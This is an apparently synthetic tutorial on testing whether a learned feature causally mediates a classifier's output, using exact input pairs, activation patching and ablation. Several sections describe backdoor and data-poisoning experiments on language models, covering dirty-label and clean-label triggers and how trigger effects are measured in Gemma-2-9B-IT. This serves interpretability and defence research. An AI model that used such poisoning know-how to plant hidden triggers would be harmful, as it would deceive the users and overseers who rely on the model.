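# Testing whether a learned feature causally mediates a classifier's output, with exact input removal as the reference

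## What it means for a feature to mediate a classifier's output

A classifier maps an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to a score for each of a set of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass the input through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones before, and the last layer produces the scores. People who examine the intermediate layers often find a quantity that rises whenever some pattern appears in the input. This suggests that the pattern affects the classification through that quantity. Causal mediation analysis, which epidemiologists and computer scientists developed to study treatments and diseases, defines this hypothesis precisely and provides a way to test it.

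A classifier might be trained to sort skin lesions into benign and malignant using photographs in which clinicians laid a ruler beside suspicious lesions more often than beside harmless ones. The trained network may then give a higher malignancy score to any photograph with a ruler in it, although the ruler has nothing to do with the disease. Researchers call a cue like this a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the classifier should detect. If a unit inside the network is active on photographs with rulers and inactive on the rest, it might carry the ruler's influence to the malignancy score, or that influence might reach the score through other parts of the network.

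### Logits, neurons and latents

A logit is the classifier's raw score for a class. The skin classifier produces two logits, one for benign and one for malignant, and a fixed function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. Logits are usually better to track, because a probability close to zero or one barely changes even when its logit changes a lot.

Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and a neuron is one entry in that list. Neurons are easy to find and count, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activation hard to interpret. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) points this out in a survey of work on language models. Many researchers therefore look at directions instead. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, with the same weights for every input,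 and its value measures how far the layer's activations point that way.

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network for finding such directions. It learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned set. Each direction in the set has a latent, a number that gives the amount of that direction in the current activations. Multiplying the latent by its direction gives its contribution to the layer, which an experimenter can subtract before running the rest of the network. The sum only approximates the original activations, though. Mueller and colleagues class sparse autoencoders as a correlational method because they learn from the activations alone, without regard to how later layers use them.

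A feature is any neuron, direction or latent that somebody claims represents something in the input. A name like "ruler feature" is a person's interpretation of its pattern of activity.

### Responding, reading and driving

People often use that name for three different claims. The first is that the feature responds to the pattern, meaning that its value is systematically higher when a ruler is in the photograph. Comparing activations on photographs with and without rulers tests this. The second is that the pattern can be read from the network's activations. The usual evidence is a probe, a small classifier trained on one layer's activations to predict whether a ruler is present. The third is that the output depends on the pattern through the feature, so a ruler would move the malignancy logit less if the feature's value were held fixed.

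Neither of the first two implies the last. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a representation may contain information by coincidence, without the model using it, and that it is hard to separate what the probe has learned from what the model has learned. A probe can also detect a different property that accompanies the intended one. In the skin classifier, for example, a ruler adds straight edges and small printed numerals to the image. Early layers respond to edges in any photograph, so a probe could detect rulers from those responses even if the later layers did not use them to compute the malignancy logit.

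In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how far readability and influence differ in a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements with an instruction to respond deceptively, and it answered True or False. The larger of the two logits determines the answer, so on this task the model is in effect a two-class classifier. They started from a known probe, a single direction in layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly, and broke it down into the 16,384 latents of a sparse autoencoder. They then ranked the latents by how closely each one's direction aligns with the probe, and again by how strongly a very small change in the latent affects the gap between the True and False logits. The two rankings had little in common. They shared 22 of their top 200 latents, where chance would give two or three.

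They then removed sets of latents from the layer and counted how often the answer flipped. The table gives the results for sets of 16, averaged over five runs of 600 statements each. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's score.

| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Shift in probe score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest contribution to the probe score, counting how active each latent is | 17.6% | 0.399 |
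| High in both rankings ("shared") | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Closest to the probe direction | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Strongest effect on the logit gap for a small change | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the latents closest to the probe direction moved the probe's output more than three times as far as removing the shared latents did, but flipped half as many answers. It also removed more than twice as much from the layer's activations, so the size of the removal doesn't explain why the shared latents flipped more answers. Every output in these runs was still a valid True or False, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that removal had just broken the model.

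The gap is real but less dramatic than the paper's headline number. The abstract reports that shared latents flip up to 27% of answers, but reaching that figure takes 54 of them. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents on one half of the statements and removed them on the other half, shared latents flipped 12.2% of answers and latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 8.5%, against 1% for random ones. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1%. The set of latents in the table's top row moved both the probe and the answer the most, so latents that move the probe can also change the answer. The method that fails is picking latents by their geometry, which ignores whether a latent is ever active. The evidence also comes from one language model, one layer and one autoencoder, and an image classifier could behave differently.

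The experiment shows that the output depends on certain latents. It does not measure how much of a pattern's effect passes through them, because it does not pair any statement with a counterpart that differs in one known respect. A flip rate measures how often the answer changes when latents are removed. Measuring how much of a ruler's effect passes through a latent requires first knowing how large that effect is.

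### Input, mediator and output

In mediation analysis, an input affects the output through an intermediate quantity, called the mediator, and may also affect it by other routes. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, and a trial that compares treated with untreated patients measures only the combined effect.

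*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the question of what share of an effect is mediated to Robins and Greenland, who formalized it in 1992, before Pearl's paper. One example is what fraction of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks does not involve high blood pressure. They imagined that blood pressure had stayed at the value it would have taken without the change in smoking, and asked how much of the effect would remain.

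The same device works for a classifier. Let x₀ be a photograph without a ruler and x₁ the same photograph with one. Let Z(x) be the feature's value when the network runs on x, and let Y(x, z) be the malignancy logit when the network runs on x with the feature held at z. Without intervention, the logit on x is Y(x, Z(x)).

The total effect is the change in the logit when the whole input switches from the original to the version with the ruler:

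T = Y(x₁, Z(x₁)) − Y(x₀, Z(x₀))

The mediated effect is the part of that change that disappears when the ruler stays in the photograph but the feature goes back to its value without the ruler:

M = Y(x₁, Z(x₁)) − Y(x₁, Z(x₀))

The direct effect is what remains, the change that the ruler causes although the feature has not moved:

D = Y(x₁, Z(x₀)) − Y(x₀, Z(x₀))

Adding the last two lines gives the first, so T = M + D for every photograph, however nonlinear the network is. A second form of the mediated effect puts the feature's ruler value into the original photograph, and with that form the mediated and direct effects need not add up to T. Dividing M by T gives the recovery fraction. If none of the ruler's influence on the logit passes through the feature, M is zero and D equals T. If all of it does, D is zero. The direct effect covers everything that bypasses this one feature, including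 paths through thousands of other neurons.

A feature's mediated effect can be large even if the feature could not have produced the change on its own. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in the presence of aspirin. If the aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is none, the drug does nothing, so the direct effect is zero and the whole recovery counts as mediated, even though aspirin alone would not have produced it. Similarly, a ruler latent could raise the malignancy logit only in combination with some other response to the ruler.

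A high value of M is also more informative when the mediator is narrower. A single latent that accounted for most of T would be a substantial finding. If the mediator is instead an entire layer that all information has to pass through, restoring it to its values on x₀ gives exactly the output for x₀, so the mediated effect equals the total effect whatever the network has learned. Mueller and colleagues cite this bottleneck as the reason whole layers are rarely used as mediators in this kind of research.

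### Running the same network under both conditions

The middle term in these definitions, Y(x₁, Z(x₀)), is the output when the ruler is present but the feature takes the value it would have without the ruler. In medicine, this is like a patient receiving the drug but taking only as much aspirin as he would have taken without it. Nobody can arrange this in an ordinary trial, because doctors would need to see how much aspirin the patient takes untreated before giving him the drug. As Pearl explains, following Robins and Greenland, they would have to test the same people twice, once under each condition. Randomising patients into two groups does not help, since each patient still shows only one of his two responses. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and they get around it with extra assumptions about how treatment, mediator and outcome are related.

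A neural network needs no such assumptions. The experimenter runs it on x₀ and records the logit and the feature's value, then runs it on x₁ and records the logit again. In a third run, also on x₁, he overwrites the feature with its value from x₀ and lets the later layers compute from there. These three runs supply every term in T, M and D for that one photograph. With its weights fixed and any randomness switched off, the network gives the same result each time, and one run does not affect the next, whereas a drug may change how a patient responds to later tests. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts neural networks with weather, brains and economies, whose smallest parts no one can measure and set with perfect accuracy.

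Vig and colleagues applied this approach to gender bias in the language model GPT-2 and several related models. In one example, given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" about 0.14 times the probability of "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to about 13. That change is a total effect, though they express it as a proportion of the starting value, while the formulas above use a plain difference. They then set individual neurons, one at a time, to the values they take on the other prompt. Over thousands of prompts, they found that a tiny fraction of the neurons had as large an effect as all of them together.

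Rerunning the network solves only half of the problem, however, because someone must also supply both inputs. Swapping a word in a sentence is easy, but it may change more than intended: replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the gender but also drops the profession, and the total effect includes the effect of that omission. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) defines a counterfactual for one particular unit whose background state is given. For the skin classifier, the unit is one photograph of one lesion, so the second photograph must show the same lesion with the same lighting, focus and skin, and differ only in the ruler.

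If the photograph came from the clinic with a ruler already in it, no such counterpart exists, because nobody took the picture without the ruler. The pixels that show the ruler contain no information about the skin underneath. The experimenter can set any activation in the network to any value, but he still can't compute T without x₀. If he instead starts from a photograph taken without a ruler and adds one himself, he has the original to use as x₀.

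## Making exact pairs by inserting a known pattern

To make an exact pair, an experimenter starts with a photograph that has no ruler in it. He stores the network's input array of pixel values and makes a copy. He then draws a ruler on the copy, using an operation that specifies exactly which pixels change and what value each one takes. He runs the network on both arrays to get the total effect T. To remove the ruler, he discards the marked copy and loads the stored original. The original contains the skin that the ruler covered, so he doesn't have to guess what it looked like, and running the network on the original again must give the same logit as before.

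Drawing a ruler on a photograph that already contains one measures the effect of a second ruler. If the experimenter suspects that rulers push the network towards "malignant", photographs of benign lesions are the natural originals to use, because the ruler is then the obvious cause of a change in answer.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, write the insertion as a function h, so that the marked version of an input x is h(x). (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language, and the name has stuck to classifiers that use shortcuts.) They measure how sensitive a classifier f is to the mark by averaging over unmarked inputs:

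S = average of ‖f(h(x)) − f(x)‖

The absolute value bars keep only the size of each change, so a rise in the logit counts the same as an equal fall. T keeps the sign and is defined for a single photograph. Anders and colleagues also study marks that were already in the data, so they have to estimate h by looking for the function whose output is closest to the images that carry the mark. In an exact pair, the experimenter chooses h.

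### Overwriting, blending and adding

For marks in images, Anders and colleagues use a blending formula for each pixel:

h(x) = a·x + (1 − a)·z

Here z is the colour of the mark and a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original that shows through. An opaque ruler has a = 0, so the marked pixel equals z whatever the original was. Skin pixels with brightness 0.35 and 0.70 might both become 0.90. Many different originals therefore produce the same marked photograph, and no calculation on that photograph alone can recover the real one.

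With a half-transparent ruler, by contrast, anyone who knows a and z can solve for the original pixel value. For example, with a = 0.5 and z = 0.90, a pixel of 0.70 becomes 0.80. In practice, rounding limits this recovery because image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. With a = 0.1, about ten neighbouring original values round to the same stored number.

Some patterns are added to the input, h(x) = x + v. For example, a faint tone added to a sound recording can be subtracted to restore the recording. This works as long as no value leaves the permitted range. On the 0 to 255 scale, adding 30 to 240 gives 270, which software clips to 255. Subtracting 30 then gives 225 instead of 240, and every other original value from 225 upwards also becomes 225. In text, deleting an inserted word restores the sentence if the word's position is known, but undoing a replacement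 requires knowing the old word.

All of this applies only when the unmarked input, x₀, is unavailable. Someone who kept x₀ can remove an opaque ruler as exactly as a faint tone, because they can go back to x₀ instead of inverting the insertion. Without x₀, they need a function that estimates the unmarked input from the marked one, and any error in that estimate becomes part of the measured effect.

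### Differences outside the mark

The two versions must be identical apart from the pattern, but ordinary image handling can easily introduce other differences. JPEG compression works on small blocks of pixels and discards fine detail within each, so the edge of a ruler can alter the skin in the same block. The problem is worse if an experimenter opens a JPEG, draws the ruler and saves only that version as a new JPEG. This changes the whole photograph slightly, so T also includes the effect of a second compression.

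Resizing computes each new pixel from several old ones, so if the ruler is inserted before resizing, its colour spreads into the skin beside it. Normalisation can change the whole photograph, because some pipelines subtract the photograph's own average brightness from every pixel. If a ruler covers 5% of the photograph and is brighter than the skin by 0.4, the average rises by 0.02, and every pixel of the lesion comes out 0.02 darker. Subtracting a constant computed once from the training data avoids this shift.

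The simplest protection is to draw the ruler last, on the array that goes straight into the first layer. Subtracting one array from the other should then give zero everywhere outside the ruler. An experimenter may have good reason to insert the ruler earlier, for example because a real ruler in a clinic's photograph would also be resized. Both versions then have to go through identical steps. T is still exact, but it also includes the effect of every change the pipeline makes because of the ruler.

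A similar problem arises in text because a language model's computation depends on the positions of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inserting a one-token word at the beginning moves every later token along by one, so activations can change for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning. The experimenter also has to realign the two versions, comparing the twelfth token of the original with the thirteenth of the marked text. If the original already filled the model's maximum length, its last token drops off. Adding a neutral filler of equal token length to the original keeps the positions fixed, but comparing the pair then measures the effect of the word relative to the filler.

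An inserted mark can also hide part of the legitimate signal. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a paper on detectors of faked speech, describes the ideal test as changing the artefact while holding the legitimate signal fixed. According to the paper, some changes to a recording's spectrum or energy may mask that signal, so a drop in performance has two possible explanations. Similarly, when a ruler is drawn across a lesion, the logit may change because of the ruler or because part of the lesion is hidden. Placing the ruler on plain skin near the border largely avoids this problem. The experimenter can also draw a plain patch of the same shape on another copy of the image and measure how much the logit changes.

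### Skin images with clean counterparts

Several collections of skin images already contain such pairs, though most were built to train software that removes hair. *OASIS* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2026) lists four in which researchers drew artificial hair onto patient photographs, with between 252 and 1,064 images each, and a set of 10,250 images that covers dark corners, the black border left by a round lens. Drawing on a real photograph gives an exact pair if the researchers keep the original. Sizikova and colleagues object that pasted hair can look unrealistic because it does not interact with the light that fell on the skin.

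Their own simulator builds a three-dimensional model of skin with a lesion, places a ruler, a calibration chart or a dark frame in the scene, and then renders the picture. It can also add hair and blood vessels by changing the skin model. The experimenter can therefore render the same scene with and without the artefact. The results look more natural than pasted marks, but the pairs are somewhat less exact. A ruler in the scene can change the light on the skin next to it, as a real one would, so the two pictures may differ outside its outline. The simulator also thins one layer of the skin to make blood vessels more visible, so an image with added vessels may differ from its counterpart in the thickness of that layer as well as in the vessels.

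Each of the dataset's 48,642 "image-mask pairs" is an image and a map that outlines the lesion or artefact, so 48,642 is not the number of exact pairs. Sizikova and colleagues count 10,000 images with hair, 10,000 with vessels, 3,988 each with rulers, charts and frames, and 6,678 with a combination of artefacts. These add up to 38,642, and the other 10,000 images presumably have no artefacts.

The simulated lesions do not represent any particular disease, so Sizikova and colleagues ran no diagnosis experiments. Computing T requires only two logits, so the test can be run without diagnosis labels. A bigger concern is that the images differ in distribution from patient photographs, and a classifier trained on patient photographs may respond differently to a simulated ruler than to a ruler in the clinic.

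### Training a classifier to use the mark

If rulers barely affect the network's output, T is close to zero and there is almost no effect for a feature to mediate. Experimenters therefore often train a network in which they know the mark matters. They insert the mark into a chosen share of one class's training images, leave the labels and the other classes unchanged, and train as usual. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a simple version with a white 5 × 5 pixel square in the corner of every automobile image and none of the cat images.

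The share of training images with the mark controls how strongly the network depends on it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained small networks to tell dogs, ships and automobiles apart. They put a coloured patch on some of the dog images, varying the share across 17 values from 0% to 100%, and trained a new network from scratch for each value. They then tested the networks on ships with the same patch, which no ship had carried in training. As the share rose, the networks increasingly classified these ships as dogs. They still recognised dogs without the patch until the share became extremely high.

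At the top of the range, the network may learn only the mark. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes networks trained to tell horses from zebras, with watermarks on different shares of the images. Beyond a share of 25%, the gap in accuracy between watermarked and clean test images grew from 3.6% to 50%. A gap of 50% means the network answered "zebra" whenever it saw a watermark and "horse" otherwise, which is right for every watermarked test image and half of the clean ones. A ruler network trained this way would have a large T but would be a poor stand-in for a skin classifier that uses both the lesion and the ruler. Training with the ruler on an intermediate share of the images would come closer to that case.

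The pattern needs to be distributed differently between the classes in the test images than in the training images. If rulers accompany malignant lesions in both sets, a network that relies only on rulers will score well. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses artificial marks in skin images and chest X-rays, and balances them between the classes in the test set, where they no longer help predict the class.

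Changing the labels as well makes the network depend more strongly on the inserted pattern. In a backdoor attack, an attacker inserts a mark, called a trigger, into training examples of other classes and relabels them as the class he wants the network to predict. The trigger is then the only thing in those examples that predicts the new label. An ordinary shortcut appears alongside real evidence for its class, so Anders and colleagues describe its influence as significantly weaker.

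Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) use both methods on language models in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*. They call an attack dirty-label if it changes the labels and clean-label if it marks only examples that already belong to the target class. The ruler in the skin photographs corresponds to the clean-label case. When they trained Gemma-2-9B-IT to sort news articles by topic, clean-label triggers produced the target answer on 94.6% to 99.9% of marked texts. Accuracy on texts without the trigger fell by only about one percentage point, so testing the model on those alone would hardly have revealed the problem.

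### The model that never saw the mark

A large T in the trained network could arise because the patch covers some pixels and looks odd, which might disturb any classifier. The control is a second network with the same design and training, but without the patch inserted into its training data. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes this comparison on small photographs of everyday objects. Adding the patch changed the prediction for 33.5% of images in the network that had learned the shortcut, and for 1.2% in its paired clean network. The 1.2% measures how often the patch changes predictions without any learned association.

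The same network can expose a faulty method, because it has no ruler effect and any analysis that reports a "ruler feature" carrying a strong one is wrong. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a series of networks trained with a microscope artefact in different shares of the melanoma images, including one network that never saw the artefact. The experiment also uses a timestamp, absent from all the training sets, as a control. In the audit images, the timestamp increasingly appears together with the artefact, so a careless analysis could credit the timestamp with the artefact's influence. Another option is to scramble the labels before training, as in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026), so that the network has no real connection between image and diagnosis to learn.

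The two networks should differ as little as possible besides the mark. Training begins with random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data can produce different networks. Using the same starting weights and order removes much of this variation, and repeating the comparison shows how much is left. Even then, neurons with the same number in the two networks may have different roles, so the safest use of the control is to compare outputs.

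### Crossing two models with two inputs

Zeng and colleagues combine the input pair and the control model in one design. They run a clean model and a poisoned model, each on a text without the trigger and on the same text with it. For each of the four runs they compute g, the logit of the attacker's target class minus the logit of the true class. Writing C for clean and P for poisoned weights, and 0 or 1 for a text without or with the trigger, they split the whole change from g(C,0) to g(P,1) into three parts:

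Trigger = g(C,1) − g(C,0)

Weights = g(P,0) − g(C,0)

Interaction = [g(P,1) − g(P,0)] − [g(C,1) − g(C,0)]

The trigger term is the effect of the trigger on a clean model, which never learned it. The weights term is the effect of the poisoned training on ordinary text. The interaction is the trigger's effect in the poisoned model minus its effect in the clean one. The three terms always add up to the total change. The table gives the results for dirty-label attacks on Gemma-2-9B-IT with news articles, using a rare token, a natural phrase or a particular style of syntax as the trigger.

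| Trigger | Whole change | Trigger term | Weights term | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare token | +27.1 | +0.7 | +2.9 | +23.5 |
| Phrase | +18.7 | +0.5 | +0.0 | +18.2 |
| Style | +15.4 | +0.3 | +1.4 | +13.7 |

The interaction makes up at least 86.6% of the change in every row. This is largely expected, since a backdoor by definition needs both the trigger and the poisoned weights, as Zeng and colleagues point out. The small trigger terms are still useful because they confirm that the chosen marks have little effect on a model not trained to react to them. The shares also depend on the scale, and the same four runs could give quite different proportions if measured in probabilities instead of logits.

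In the poisoned model, T is g(P,1) − g(P,0), which equals the trigger term plus the interaction. For the rare token, T is 24.2, while the whole change is 27.1. The remaining 2.9 is present without the trigger, because the poisoned weights shift the output towards the target class even on ordinary text. A recovery fraction therefore has to use 24.2 as its denominator. With 27.1, a feature that carried the trigger's entire effect would appear to carry only 89% of it.

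Unlike a rare token, which occupies one place in the text, the style trigger affects the syntax of the whole sentence. Because the original is stored, the difference between the two runs is still exact, but the pattern is now everything that changed in the rewriting, which may include emphasis or word choice.

### The effect that one pair measures

An exact pair gives the total effect, T, of one insertion on one network for one input. Moving or lengthening the ruler, choosing another lesion or retraining the network creates a new pair, which may have a different T. For the pair itself, T has no sampling error, because both outputs were measured directly. Averaging T over a hundred photographs and applying the result to untested photographs introduces uncertainty. Applying it to real rulers adds more, because photographers placed those rulers for a reason.

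This makes T a firm reference for claims about features, but it does not identify the feature that carries the effect, because the insertion usually changes many activations at once. In the poisoned Gemma model, Zeng and colleagues describe one sparse autoencoder latent whose average value rises from 0.4 to 14.1 when the trigger appears, another whose average rises from 28.7 to 52.9, and a third whose average falls from 13.0 to zero. Each could carry a large part of T or just change alongside whatever does.

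If a latent has exactly the same value in both versions of the text, its mediated effect is zero, because restoring its original value changes nothing. A small change makes a large effect unlikely. Zeng and colleagues describe a latent that averages 2.8 in the clean model and about 9.5 in the poisoned model, but rises only from 9.5 to 9.8 when the trigger appears. This latent may well affect how the poisoned model treats text in general, but a shift of 0.3 would have to move the logits a long way to account for much of the trigger's effect. To test latents that do change substantially, the experimenter has to leave the trigger in the text and reset them inside the network.

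## Removing the feature inside the network

To reset a feature, the experimenter stops the network partway through its computation, changes one quantity and lets the remaining layers run. Researchers call this patching when the new value comes from a run on another input, and ablation when it is a fixed value such as zero or an average. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure for language models. The ruler test patches the feature's value from the run on the original photograph, x₀, into the run on the photograph with the ruler, x₁. The rest of the edited layer keeps its values from x₁. Later layers run on the edited activations, so everything in them that depends on the feature changes too. Two quick checks catch most programming errors. Overwriting the feature with its existing value must leave the logit unchanged, and replacing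 every activation in a layer that all information passes through with its value from x₀ must give the logit for x₀.

A feature usually has more than one value per input, because language models compute activations at each token and many image networks compute them at each location in the picture. A ruler neuron, for example, may be active all along the ruler. Restoring it at only one location can miss most of its influence, so testing the whole feature requires restoring it everywhere.

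### Neurons, directions and latents

Suppose a layer has three neurons, with activations h₁ = (4, 1, 3) on the photograph with the ruler and h₀ = (1, 1, 2) on the original. Restoring the first neuron to its value on the original gives (1, 1, 3).

For a direction with weights v, scaled to length one, the value on h₁ is v·h₁. The edit moves the activations along v until that value equals the one on h₀:

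h′ = h₁ − (v·h₁ − v·h₀) v

With v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the direction's value is 3.2 with the ruler and 1.4 without it. Subtracting 1.8 times v from h₁ gives (2.92, −0.44, 3) and lowers the direction's value to 1.4. The second neuron, which was 1 in both photographs, is now negative.

For a sparse autoencoder latent, the starting point is the autoencoder's description of the layer:

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + e

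Each f is a latent, d is the direction it contributes, b is a constant, and e is the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. To reset latent j, the experimenter changes only its own contribution:

h′ = h₁ + (fⱼ(x₀) − fⱼ(x₁)) dⱼ

The other latents, the constant and the error are the same in h′ as in h₁. The alternative is to change the latent, rebuild the layer from the autoencoder's sum and pass the result to the rest of the network. This also drops the error e, so the logit responds to two changes. If resetting the latent lowers the logit by 1.2 and losing the error lowers it by another 0.5, the experimenter will attribute the whole drop of 1.7 to the latent.

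The error is often too large to ignore. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found that it accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Removing the errors from the running total that passes from layer to layer severely disrupted the model. But when e is kept, any part of the ruler's influence that lies in the error remains after the edit and counts towards the direct effect.

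An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, and running the network once for each takes a long time. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate the effects first. They multiply each latent's change between the two inputs by the slope of the output with respect to that latent, and one backward pass through the network computes all the slopes. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared slope-based estimates with real ablations of single latents in four pairs of language model and autoencoder. When the ablation had any effect, the estimate had the correct sign in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from a linear fit between the latent and the output. A correct sign doesn't show that the estimated size is accurate, so the estimates are best used to choose which latents to test by ablation.

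### Choosing the replacement value

Suppose a latent has the value 9 on the photograph with the ruler, 2 on the original, and 4 on average over the whole dataset, and each unit of it adds 0.2 to the malignancy logit. The result depends on what the experimenter puts in its place:

| Replacement | New value | Fall in the logit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | 1.8 |
| Dataset mean | 4 | 1.0 |
| Value on the stored original | 2 | 1.4 |

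The ruler raised the latent by 7, so its effect through the latent is 1.4. Setting the latent to zero also removes the 2 units that the skin produced without any ruler. Setting it to the mean leaves some of the ruler's contribution in place here, because the mean comes partly from other photographs with rulers. On a photograph whose original value was 6, using the mean would remove too much.

Setting a feature to zero can also miss its effect completely. One latent in the poisoned Gemma model averaged 13.0 on ordinary text and fell to zero when the trigger appeared. Setting it to zero on triggered text does nothing, but restoring it to 13.0 might undo part of the trigger's effect.

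*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the general objection that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, with no reason to be neutral. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) adds that an unusual zero can itself be a strong signal to later parts of the network, and prefers the mean as the best guess when the real value is withheld. Some features do have a natural zero. A sparse autoencoder latent is inactive on most inputs, and if it is inactive on the original input x₀, zero is its actual value there. For attention heads, which move information between tokens, *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) cites a specific property as the reason zero is a valid reference.

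The choice of replacement matters because, as Li and Janson (2024) explain in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replacing a value deletes the information it carried but may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The later layers respond as if to a different input, or to a contradictory mixture that never occurred in training. To separate the two effects, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions. Any other replacement that carries no information about the input deletes just as much, so its extra damage must come from spoofing.

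They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. They ablated its attention heads and its other main blocks one at a time. The "paired input" in the table is the same sentence with different random names. The middle column gives the damage at the median component as a multiple of the damage caused by the best constant, calculated from their ratios. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the ranking from the paired input.

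| Replacement | Damage relative to best constant | Rank correlation with paired input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.590 |
| Value on a random sentence | 5.6 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 0.825 |
| Paired input | 1.1 | 1 |
| Best constant | 1 | 0.907 |

By this measure, spoofing caused most of the damage from zero and mean ablation on this task. Substituting a value from a paired input did nearly as little damage as substituting a constant that Li and Janson had optimised for the purpose. They still object to using paired inputs, because the substituted value depends on the rest of the sentence and may carry information that an ablation should delete.

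That objection is sound if the goal is to measure how well the model could do without the component. A mediation test, however, should undo only what the ruler changed and preserve any information the ruler latent may also carry about the lesion. Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar point with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Its activations encode that the text is in English, that it concerns a landmark and that a location should come next, and ablation disturbs all of this at once. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

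Testing mediation requires Z(x₀), the feature's value on this photograph without the ruler. Only the stored original gives that value. Another patient's photograph would give the value for a different lesion, and a retouched photograph would give it for a guess at the skin under the ruler.

### Taking the feature out and putting it in

The mediated effect M leaves the ruler in the photograph and takes its influence out of the feature. The second form, written M′ here, does the reverse:

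Removal: M = Y(x₁, Z(x₁)) − Y(x₁, Z(x₀))

Insertion: M′ = Y(x₀, Z(x₁)) − Y(x₀, Z(x₀))

Removing the feature tests whether it is necessary for the ruler's effect, and inserting it tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda call these experiments noising and denoising. The names can be confusing because the "clean" input is the one that produces the behaviour under study, here the photograph with the ruler.

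The two results agree if the feature influences the logit equally with and without the ruler, and otherwise they can differ widely. Suppose the four possible runs give these malignancy logits:

| | Feature at its value without the ruler | Feature at its value with the ruler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph without the ruler | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| Photograph with the ruler | −1.0 | +1.0 |

The total effect is 1.0 − (−2.0) = 3.0. Removal gives 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0, but insertion gives only −1.5 − (−2.0) = 0.5. A network could behave like this if a later unit needed both the feature and some other response to the ruler. The original photograph does not produce that other response, so raising the feature there has little effect on the output.

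The gap of 1.5 between removal and insertion is the interaction between feature and input. Epidemiologists call it the mediated interaction, as in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*. Removal includes it in the mediated effect. The direct effect D in this example is 1.0, so removal and D add up to the total of 3.0, but insertion and D add up to 1.5. In Pearl's aspirin example, the interaction is the whole effect, so insertion gives zero and removal gives the entire recovery.

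The opposite pattern arises when the ruler activates two features and either is enough to raise the logit from −2.0 to 1.0. Removing only one of them leaves the logit unchanged, while inserting either into the original raises it by the full 3.0. The removal test can also miss a feature if later layers compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two patterns as an AND gate, where removal detects both features, and an OR gate, where insertion does.

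Both tests can attribute the same effect to more than one feature. If a ruler feature in an early layer affects the logit only through another ruler feature in a late layer, restoring either one undoes the same effect, and the two values of M add up to more than T.

Published results need some care because "natural indirect effect" can refer to either insertion or removal. Pearl defined the indirect effect by insertion. He also showed that subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the removal effect, which is the indirect effect of the reverse change, from x₁ to x₀, with its sign switched. Vig and colleagues followed Pearl's definition when they changed neurons in GPT-2. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) uses removal but also calls it the natural indirect effect. Statisticians who distinguish the two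 call removal the total indirect effect and insertion the pure indirect effect.

The recovery fraction uses removal because removal measures how much of the ruler's effect would disappear without the feature's response. Insertion requires only one more run per photograph, and comparing the two shows how much of the mediated effect depends on the rest of the network also responding to the ruler.

### Activations the network does not normally produce

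In the three-neuron example, resetting a direction made the second neuron's activation negative. Many networks use neurons whose activations can never be negative, so no photograph could produce the edited activations in those networks. The network still computes a logit exactly from the edited activations, but that logit may reflect a response that never occurs in normal use.

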